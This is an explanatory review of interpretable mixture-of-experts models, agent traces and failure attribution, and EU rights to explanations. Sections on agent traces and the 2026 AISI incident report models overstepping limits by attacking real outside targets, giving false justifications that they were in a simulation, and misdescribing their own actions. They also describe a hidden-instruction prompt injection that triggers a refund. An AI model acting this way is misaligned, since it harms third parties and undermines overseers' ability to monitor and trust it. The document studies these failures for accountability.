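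On time series, using a readable selector did not reduce accuracy. The mixture that used one had the lowest error, sometimes tied, in 16 of 27 comparisons with neural networks and simpler models. But a single linear regression beat all four neural networks in 18 of the 27, so most of these problems suited simple rules.

One compromise is to send only the easy cases to readable experts. On the Rossmann data, one such system used small trees for 43% of cases and an opaque network for the rest, and had an overall error of 452. Someone reading its log would get a good explanation for fewer than half of the predictions, but could tell which ones.

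Ismail and colleagues print the whole of one small model, which forecasts electricity use from three earlier readings, a, b and c. Its two experts are:

expert 1: −0.049a − 0.29b + 1.17c

expert 2: −0.081a − 0.23b + 1.13c

If all three readings are 100, the experts' forecasts are 83.1 and 81.9. The experts are nearly redundant for such readings, so it hardly matters which one the log records. Engmann and colleagues needed ablations to establish something similar for language models, but here a reader can do it with simple arithmetic.

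Readable rules also seem to help people predict a model. Fifteen participants judged whether a sales forecast would rise, fall or stay the same after a change in the inputs. They were right 69% of the time with the mixture's own rules and 42% of the time with SHAP explanations of a neural network; guessing would give 33%. The R5 robot study lacked this kind of prediction test. However, the two explanations described different models, and the mixture was much less accurate than the network, so the result may mostly show that simple models are easier to predict.

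### Replacing a neural agent with small trees

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) applied the idea in *MoËT* to agents that act over many steps. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, then trained a mixture of decision trees to imitate it. The selector is linear, and in one version it picks a single tree for each decision.

Ordinary decision trees can't learn by gradual adjustment as neural networks do, so training alternates between the trees and the selector. For each example, tree j gets a share of responsibility

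h_j = g_j P_j / Σ g_k P_k

where g_j is the selector's probability for the tree and P_j is the probability the tree gives to the correct action. If the selector is undecided between two trees that give the correct action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Each tree is then rebuilt with the examples weighted by its shares, and the selector moves towards the same shares.

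The mixture can be much smaller than a single tree. In one grid example, the best policy is to go left below a diagonal line and right above it. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time has to approximate the diagonal with steps, which took 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. The mixture needed 3 nodes on both, because its selector can split the grid along the diagonal.

In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the best mixture chose the same action as the neural network over 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the best single tree. In Lunarlander, a mixture with one active tree per decision scored over 260, compared with about 215 for the best single tree and 191 for the network that both imitated. The mixture may have outscored the network partly because it was selected as the best of many trained models.

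The CartPole mixture also shows why the selector's rule has to accompany the log. One expert always pushes left and the other always pushes right, so "expert 2 was active" only repeats the action. The explanation is in the selector, which chooses right if

2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole velocity > −1.

Because the whole policy is a set of explicit rules, a theorem prover can check it. Vasic and colleagues proved that their CartPole policies keep the pole near upright for ten steps in a simplified linear model of the physics. The proofs took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight, so this advantage may shrink quickly as systems grow. Larger trees are also harder to read. Vasic and colleagues suggest that a person can follow trees up to about depth 10 if they use few features, but single trees for the video game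 Pong kept improving up to depth 30.

Using more varied experts might keep each rule short. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) combine different kinds of readable expert in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*. They report accuracy competitive with mixtures of trees and with random forests, which pool the predictions of many trees.

A readable rule explains less when its inputs are opaque. The braking system's 8-metre gap might come from a neural network that misclassified a shadow as a car. "Expert 2, gap 8 metres" would still explain why the system braked given that estimate, and would point the engineer towards the camera network instead of the braking rule, but it would not explain the estimate. Ismail and colleagues worked with inputs such as the number of customers in a shop, and left images and text to future work.

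### Agents that act on their own reports

An agent with a complicated internal state can still produce a readable report of it. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, trained an agent to use such reports to decide what to do. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness:

- Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour is consistent with its report.
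- Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the behaviour follows the report when someone changes it.

In Pearl's terms, correlational faithfulness concerns P(behaviour | report), and causal faithfulness concerns P(behaviour | do(report)).

The agent searches a virtual building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a made-up name, and the agent earns a reward for finding the duck named in an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai". The names usually stay in the same rooms between searches, so remembering them helps. The report z lists the room in which the agent believes each duck to be.

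The usual way to get a report is to train a decoder, a small network that reads the agent's memory m and outputs z. The decoder's reports can be accurate and match the agent's movements, but they have no causal faithfulness because they don't feed back into the agent. Changing "red room" to "blue room" in a report can't change where the agent goes.

Feeding the report back to the agent as an extra input creates a path:

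new memory = f(observation, z, m)

This barely helped in the experiments. The report contains only information that is already in the memory, so the agent gains little by learning to use the report. The robot controller that could infer its next movement from the camera images had the same problem.

Roy and colleagues solved it by sometimes replacing the memory with m₀, the blank one from the start of the episode:

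new memory = f(observation, z, m₀)

The agent then has to rely on the report to find the duck. In one version of the training, this happened at random, at 3% of steps, and the agent learned from the rewards that followed. Two other versions used recorded episodes. One trained the agent to rebuild its lost memory from the report, and the other trained it to choose the actions it would have chosen with its memory intact.

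The researchers measured causal faithfulness by inserting a report that placed the duck in a random room and recording whether the agent went there next. The ordinary decoder had no effect, and feeding its output back raised the result only slightly above chance. All three training methods raised causal faithfulness substantially, while correlational faithfulness stayed about the same. Comparing reports with behaviour would therefore have shown little difference between agents that used their reports and agents that did not.

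When the report was a sentence, such as one placing the gavagai in the red room, training from rewards still worked best. Training the agent to imitate its usual actions worked moderately well, and training it to rebuild its memory failed. Inserting a true report also helped the agent find ducks whose names the researchers had just shuffled, so a person could use the reports to steer it.

The researchers had to blank the agent's memory whenever they changed a report, because the agent had learned to depend on reports only when its memory was blank. In normal use, the memory is intact and contains much the same information as the reports. The experiments therefore show that the agent can act on its reports, but not that the report in a given log entry caused the next movement. Roy and colleagues suggest training with memories from later in the episode, so that the agent learns to combine a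 changed report with what it already remembers. They also note that a full answer to "why did you do that?" might include goals and plans as well as beliefs.

### Language models with narrower experts

Nobody can write a language model's experts as short rules, but designers can try to give each expert a narrower job. Lasy and colleagues argue that ordinary experts cover unrelated subjects because there are too few experts to go round. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built a model with 262,144 experts in every layer. To save memory, it stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and combines them in pairs:

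E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

Here U_i and b_i belong to the first half, V_j and c_j to the second, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

The better of two Monet designs performed modestly worse than ordinary models of similar size trained on the same amount of text. Its average score across eight benchmarks was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower. When the prompts included five worked examples, the gap was 0.7 to 1.7 points, and it was widest for the largest model, which had 4.1 billion parameters.

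Park and colleagues checked the experts' purity by switching them off. They counted an expert as a specialist in a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly there as in any other subject. Switching off a subject's specialists lowered accuracy in that subject by 2.7 points on average, and usually changed accuracy in other subjects much less. The loss was 5.5 points in chemistry, which is a lot for a model that scored about 35% on an exam where guessing gives 25%. In law it was only 0.8 points, so either the specialists held little of the model's legal knowledge or the model had little to begin with.

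The results for programming languages are more convincing. Switching off the Python specialists in a version trained on code cut the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 1.1 points for five other languages.

These experiments support claims about large groups of experts. About 2.2% of experts specialised in each subject, or more than 5,000 per layer if spread evenly, so the tests don't show what any one of them does. The evidence about single experts consists of examples, and some of the labels are doubtful. Park and colleagues label one expert "Bay Areas", but in seven of the ten passages they show for it, the highlighted word is "Water", in the names of bodies such as the South Florida Water Management District. They call their methods for choosing experts "basic and minimal".

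Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, judged Monet less favourably. They trained small models on records of chess games, where the board position provides a correct answer for comparison. One score measured how well the position could be reconstructed from a layer's neurons. An ordinary model without experts scored 0.61, the two Monet designs scored 0.53 and 0.48, and a standard mixture of experts scored 0.73. Yang and colleagues suspect that the way Monet combines its experts' parts prevents the experts from working independently. The models were tiny and the test concerned neurons, so the result doesn't contradict the Python one, but it suggests that having more experts doesn't automatically make them easier to interpret.

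The paper's own design, MoE-X, scored 0.84. It has only eight experts per layer. Its two changes are that each expert sets negative values to zero, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, and that the router favours the experts it predicts will use the fewest neurons. On ordinary web text, the smaller MoE-X model had a perplexity about 6% higher (worse) than a standard mixture of experts, while the larger one's was about 4% lower.

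Almost all the improvement came from the change inside the experts, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the new router. An engineer would need a log of neurons to benefit from this change, because the name of one of eight experts is still too broad. Knowing that the new router chose an expert because it was likely to use few neurons is also unhelpful.

An expert that can do only one thing may still do something that a person can't name. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe their very simple experts as single-purpose "by construction". But when they inspected the ten words that each of 8,192 experts promoted most, they found that only about 15% of the experts were clear specialists. Another 65% were moderately mixed, and most of the rest handled very common words and stray symbols or turned one kind of word into another.

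These results don't show that the designs would work in much larger models. Park and colleagues tested switching experts off only in models with 1.4 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether experts stay as narrow even in their own 4.1-billion-parameter version.

### Recording how the router reached its choice

All these language models leave the router's choice largely unexplained. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, address this by giving the routers a separate notepad, a list of 128 numbers that the experts can't access. Each layer adds something to the notepad, and every later router uses it along with the hidden state. The notepad's effect on expert a's lead over expert b is then an exact sum:

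(w_a − w_b) · s = Σ (w_a − w_b) · Δs_l

Here, s is the notepad's current content, Δs_l is what layer l added, and w_a and w_b are the router's weights for the two experts.

For example, the record might show that the notepad put expert 3 ahead of expert 7 by 1.2 points, with 0.9 from layer 2, 0.5 from layer 5 and −0.2 from layer 8. This is far more detail than an ordinary log contains, and it adds less than 1% to the computation. The routers also rely heavily on the notepad, since removing its contribution changed which experts they picked in 87.6% of decisions in one family of models and 69.9% in the other.

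But the hidden state also affects the choice, and the record doesn't break down that part. If the hidden state had favoured expert 7 by 1.5 points, expert 7 would have come out ahead despite the notepad. Javat and Kazakov say that the record is not a complete causal explanation. A different score, based on how sensitive the router is to each addition, better predicted what happened when they removed one. The additions also have no names, so an engineer could learn that layer 2 did most to favour expert 3 but would still have to find out what layer 2 had responded to.

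## Tool-call and handoff logs in language-model agents

A language-model agent does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and sometimes by handing work to other agents. The tools and other agents are its modules, and the language model is the selector. The log of a run, usually called a trace, is much easier to read than a list of expert numbers because most of its entries are in ordinary words.

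### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, has drafted conventions for these traces. The basic unit is the span, which records one operation from start to finish. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. A separate document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers calls to the model, each of which produces either a response or a request to use a tool. A handoff can appear as one agent invoking another.

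The traces in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are unusually detailed. Each step lists the acting agent, everything it received (including its instructions and other agents' messages) and its output. For tool calls, the traces also list the tool's name, arguments, result and status.

A trace like this is very good at establishing facts, such as whether an agent made a payment, how much it paid and whether it looked up the policy first. That makes it valuable for accountability, and European law requires logs for some AI systems. Traces can also show how common a problem is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three but missed a set of transcripts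 containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

Unlike an expert in a language model, a tool usually does what its name says. Programmers wrote `pay_refund` to pay refunds, and they can read its code and test it. So an engineer can normally answer two of the four questions, whether the module matches its name and what inside it produced the action. The engineer can also usually tell that a different tool would have done something else. That leaves the question of why the model called this tool with these arguments.

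Sub-agents are an exception. A name such as "researcher" describes the job the developer assigned, but the sub-agent is another language model and may do that job badly or do a different one.

### A refund of $180

Suppose a customer writes that their $180 headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. A triage agent passes the case to a refunds agent, which looks up the policy and issues the refund.

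| Step | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handoff to refunds agent | "Order 5512, headphones, $180. Customer is owed a refund." |
| 2 | Model call | Requests a policy lookup |
| 3 | `look_up_policy("damaged goods")` | "Refund the full price within 30 days." |
| 4 | Model call | Requests a payment |
| 5 | `pay_refund(5512, 180)` | "Paid" |

It is natural to conclude that the agent paid because the policy allowed it. But by step 4 the agent had also read the customer's message and the triage note, and either could have determined the payment. Or the agent may pay the full price whenever a customer complains, perhaps because its training rewarded satisfied customers. All four agents would produce the trace above. They differ in what they would pay if one input changed:

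| What the payment depends on | Policy allows only store credit | Customer asks for $150 | Note doesn't mention a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | $0 | $180 | $180 |
| The customer's request | $180 | $150 | $180 |
| The triage note | $180 | $180 | $0 |
| None of these | $180 | $180 | $180 |

Real agents may be harder to tell apart. If either the policy or the note is enough on its own to make the agent pay, changing one at a time has no effect, and the agent looks like the one in the last row even though both inputs matter. A language model also usually samples its output, so the same agent might have refused in three runs out of ten, and a single trace doesn't show this.

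The trace also doesn't show which step caused a mistaken refund. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The call to the refund tool causes the loss, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. Disabling the tool would stop the loss, but the agent would still be prone to following instructions hidden in messages.

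### Finding the faulty agent and step

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of diagnosis in multi-agent systems. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs. For each run, human annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step where a correct action would have led to success. A language model reads the trace and tries to name the same agent and step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a best accuracy of 14.2% for naming the step.

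Failures in Who&When are hard to diagnose partly because its traces contain only what the agents wrote, and not what they read. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of its failures from such logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete traces, and gave judges the correct answer to each task. With the full trace, their main method identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. With outputs alone, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Most of the drop in step accuracy came from removing the inputs, which is a strong argument for logging them.

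Even 30% is low, but the labels are doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 Who&When failures and considered the official label uncertain in 14. Often the agents had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake. In one case, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5's average accuracy was 53% on the 15 clear cases and 7% on the uncertain ones.

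Experts also disagree about what the agents should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 traces and differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. Analysts judge a step against different foils. One who expects the agents to start with a web search will fault a step that another, who is happy for them to start by writing code, considers fine. The paper also reports that language models do much better at identifying faulty steps when they can propose several and the experts' differing views all count as correct. But a step that an expert faults may still have made no difference to the outcome.

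Which agent is to blame for a failure also depends on how blame is defined, even when the trace is the same. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, since the run was recoverable until then. Someone looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run would blame the first agent.

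Some failures leave no faulty entry in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels failures on a customer-service benchmark by looking for the database change that caused the run to fail. If the agent failed because it left something out, there is no such change, so the paper labels the point where the agent gave up. If an agent should have checked the customer's identity and didn't, a reader of the trace will notice only if they know the check was required.

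### Failures with a known cause

One way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only runs in which the injected error turned success into failure. Its labels are therefore much better evidence about the cause than an annotator's opinion.

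Injected errors can be easy to locate without understanding what went wrong. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs from an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the error was in the last step with written reasoning, because the steps after the injection recorded none. A rule that always picks that step is therefore right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these labels, scored 58.8%.

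Judges trained on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, these judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4.2. The trained judges had relied heavily on where the reasoning stopped. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Some of those high scores may come from similar cues.

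Testing judges only on injected errors can also lead a developer to choose one that does worse on natural failures. On a different benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural failures, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural failures.

Sometimes a failure comes from a defective task rather than from an agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that classifies failures on a software benchmark by which of the two was at fault. The best version could run code and tests as well as read the trace, and it agreed with human annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other.

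### Rerunning with one step changed

Changing the suspect step and letting the agents continue from there tests a diagnosis more directly. *AgenTracer* (2025) does this to label training data, replacing actions with correct ones until it finds the step that decided the failure. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained on these labels beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

DoVer uses reruns to test a judge's diagnosis. It splits a trace wherever the agents made a new plan, asks a language model what went wrong in each part, and edits the plan or an instruction accordingly, keeping everything before the edit the same. This turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes on two sets of general assistant tasks, and 49% on mathematics problems with a different agent system. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the diagnoses and left the rest undecided.

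DoVer also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, which makes it hard to identify one responsible step. If the refunds agent misread the policy, an engineer could prevent the bad payment by rewording the policy, correcting the agent's next message or adding a supervisor. As with edits to a language model's weights, a successful repair doesn't show that the original mistake was at the repaired step.

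CausalFlow is open to the same objection. For each step in a failed run, a language model proposes up to three corrections, and the step counts as causally responsible if any of them leads to success. The language model also gets feedback about the failure, so a "correction" could work by supplying the missing answer at a harmless step. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. But they reran what followed the changed step only on the programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, spread over three benchmarks, a model predicted what would have happened, so those repairs are closer to informed guesses than to experiments.

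Shah's method takes the agent back to a decision and has the same model choose again repeatedly, without trying to improve the step. If the outcome often changes, it depended on what the model happened to choose from that point on.

Redrawing a step also reruns everything after it, which complicates the results. Suppose the refunds agent makes three decisions and only the second matters, with an even chance of going wrong. Redrawing the first decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 50%, just as redrawing the second does, because the second is redrawn in both cases. Redrawing the third leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference, which here is the second.

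This rule can't divide the blame when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. Shah tested an artificial case of this kind, in which each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If one mistake stays in place, redrawing the other cuts the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, so each step seems to account for 0.7 of the failure. That adds up to 1.4, although redrawing both steps only cuts the rate by 0.91, to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, averages each step's effect over both situations:

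½ × (1 − 0.3) + ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) = 0.455

The two shares add up to the correct total of 0.91. Shah's program estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45. But these were artificial systems with known answers, and the refund demonstration used imitation tools, whereas an engineer can't rerun a real payment 50 times.

So far, reruns have improved accuracy only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the system from the steps it suspected, it identified the right step in six more of the 220 failures. The reruns only checked candidates the method had already found by reading, so they couldn't help much if the true step was not among them. The method was also scored against expert judgements, so a rerun that correctly contradicted an expert would have counted as an error.

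### Whether the rerun matches the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who says an agent acted because of something in its history should rerun the agent with that part of the history changed. They also want researchers to measure, before changing anything, whether the restored system behaves like the original.

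Their own test shows why. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed set of actions instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

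The final result was the same every time, so checking it alone would have missed the problem, as would comparing the copies with one another. It isn't clear how often such a mismatch would change a language model's behavior. Models also add variation. The mixture-of-experts model's routers picked different experts on a second engine, and Shah notes that commercial models can give different outputs even on their least random setting. If exact replay is impossible, an engineer has to compare many reruns with the change against many without it.

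The engineer also has to decide what to restore. If an agent has already paid the wrong customer, deleting that payment from its history doesn't bring the money back. A rerun from the edited history tests the effect of what the agent read, not the full effect of the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each bug came with a clean copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work.

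Collecting more traces doesn't remove the need for reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at a safety benchmark in which harmful instructions reach agents by different routes. They found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had arrived in responses from online services, but 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered their attacks that way. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how people built the benchmark, rather than any special danger in service responses.

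### The 2026 cyber-testing incident

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to explain an incident involving AI agents it was testing. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of the agents' hacking abilities, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

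The records showed what the agents had done but didn't settle why. Axios reports that AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. This uncertainty matters because a model that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise needs a different remedy from one that knows they are real and acts anyway.

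In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated by recreating the test in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that attacks did not become rarer when the model was told that the target was a real, uninvolved person, although they should have if this belief explained them. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

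This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that the model thought the targets were fictional, and reading the original trace could not have provided it. It isn't conclusive, because the recreated targets really were simulated and the model may not have believed what it was told.

Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, identifies unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. They disagree even though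 both had access to detailed records and reruns.

### The agent's stated reasoning

Many traces include text in which the model reasons about what to do next. The refunds agent might write, "The policy allows a full refund, so I will pay $180." An agent that would have paid whatever the policy said could write the same sentence, so the text doesn't establish why the agent paid, which the tool calls also leave open.

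Reasoning text is useful for finding errors. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, three judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. But a judge can use the text to find a mistake even if the text doesn't describe what led the model to make it.

There is plenty of evidence that what a model writes about its actions can differ from what it did or why. The image model Thyme often described crops it had not made, and Karnik and colleagues' robot model performed about as well when its reasoning was replaced with gibberish. Mythos 5's invalid justifications are another example, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

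Omissions from a model's reasoning can also be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that placed the same false claim either in a model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. A model may therefore be able to recognise a mistake even when its reasoning contains no objection to it.

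In some agents, stated reasoning still affects what the agent does next. An engineer can test this as they would test a robot's subgoal, by overwriting the refunds agent's sentence with "The policy allows only store credit". If the agent then stops paying, the sentence has some influence, though the agent might also stop because its reasoning now contradicts the policy it has just read. A second rerun, with both the policy and the sentence changed, would help distinguish these explanations.

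## European law: the duty to keep logs and the right to an explanation

An engineer who doubts an agent's stated reasoning can rerun the agent with one sentence changed, but someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software has to ask the bank. European Union (EU) law gives people some rights to an explanation, and it separately requires certain AI systems to keep logs. A company can comply fully with the logging duty and still owe the applicant an explanation.

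### Who owes what to whom

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless its purpose is to detect fraud (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government).

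| Article | Who has the duty | Who receives something | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | No particular person | A system that can keep logs |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Information for interpreting and using the output |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the decision |

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. These are mostly engineering purposes. The appliedAI Institute's developer guide, *Record-Keeping*, recommends logging each use of a model to trace the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's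 compliance notes, also titled *Record-Keeping*.

Article 12 doesn't require the log to show why the system produced its output. Its most specific requirements are for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. An investigator could learn from such a log that an officer confirmed a match at 14:05, but not which features of the face led to the match.

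An ordinary log may record too little even for the purposes in Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and error messages is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a bank's log might show that a loan officer clicked "confirm" but not whether the officer had looked at the application.

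Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A bank that deploys such a system receives this information, but its customers have no claim to it under this article.

The customer's own right to an explanation is in Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. In these cases, the European Commission's text of *Article 86* requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the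 decision and of the decision's "main elements".

### The lender's answer

Suppose a lender has two scoring models. The standard model scores applicants with at least 24 months of credit history, and a "thin-file" model scores everyone else. The lender refuses an applicant with ten months of history. When she asks why, the lender replies that the thin-file model handled her case.

This is an accurate module log entry, and it partly describes the AI system's role. The applicant can learn from it that a model scored her, but not whether the score alone determined the outcome or whether a loan officer could have overruled it. If the lender added that its software automatically refuses anyone who scores below 600, that would probably be enough to explain the system's role.

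The applicant still wouldn't know what had lowered her score, so she wouldn't have the main elements of the decision. A lender could therefore satisfy the first part of Article 86 without satisfying the second. Its lawyers might reply that the article doesn't define "main elements", and that a score below 600 was the main element. The act's preamble makes this hard to defend. Recital 171, which Wendehorst and Dorffner reproduce, calls for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant who knows only the name of a model and her score has little to dispute.

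### A €10 phone contract

An older right, in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that the company's account didn't match the facts.

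That court's expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision is enough.

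The ruling on detailed descriptions applies directly to logs. A lender could send an applicant a complete, ordered record of every component that ran, with its inputs and outputs, and still not have explained the decision. A full trace of a language-model agent would be even harder for the applicant to use.

The words "actually applied" also require what researchers call a faithful explanation, since a statement about equal weighting can be concise and intelligible but wrong. The Court held that if the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one CK received, the company had to explain the difference.

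The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This would answer the kind of what-if question that Woodward's account of explanation requires. The Court did not make this the only acceptable form of explanation, and it left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

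### Changing the applicant's data

The lender can produce this kind of explanation by rerunning its system. Suppose the applicant earns €2,000 a month and has had three addresses in two years, and the results are as follows:

| Change to her data | Model that runs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Thin-file | 560 | Refused |
| Income of €2,500 | Thin-file | 575 | Refused |
| One address in two years | Thin-file | 615 | Approved |
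| 24 months of credit history | Standard | 580 | Refused |

The lender could now tell her that its software refused the loan automatically because she scored 560 and needed 600, and that she would have passed if she had lived at one address. This would explain both the system's role and at least one main element of the decision. If the lender had counted a temporary stay with her parents as a move, she could then point out the mistake.

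The original reply was misleading as well as incomplete. Someone who hears that a thin-file model handled the case will naturally assume that the thin file was the problem. The applicant might wait another 14 months to build up her credit history, only for the standard model to refuse her too. This is also a reason to rerun the whole system, including the rule that selects a model. Testing the thin-file model alone would show how it scores a longer history, but in practice the rule would send such an application to the standard model.

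An explanation of this kind can still be unhelpful. A lender that wanted to avoid questions about addresses could tell the applicant only that she would have passed with an income of €10,000 a month, which may be true. Changing one fact at a time can also mislead if either of two facts is enough for a refusal, as with the refunds agent. The lender should therefore report the changes that are smallest or most within the applicant's control, and test some combinations of changes.

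### Which right applies

The GDPR right applies only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA broadened this category considerably. An agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

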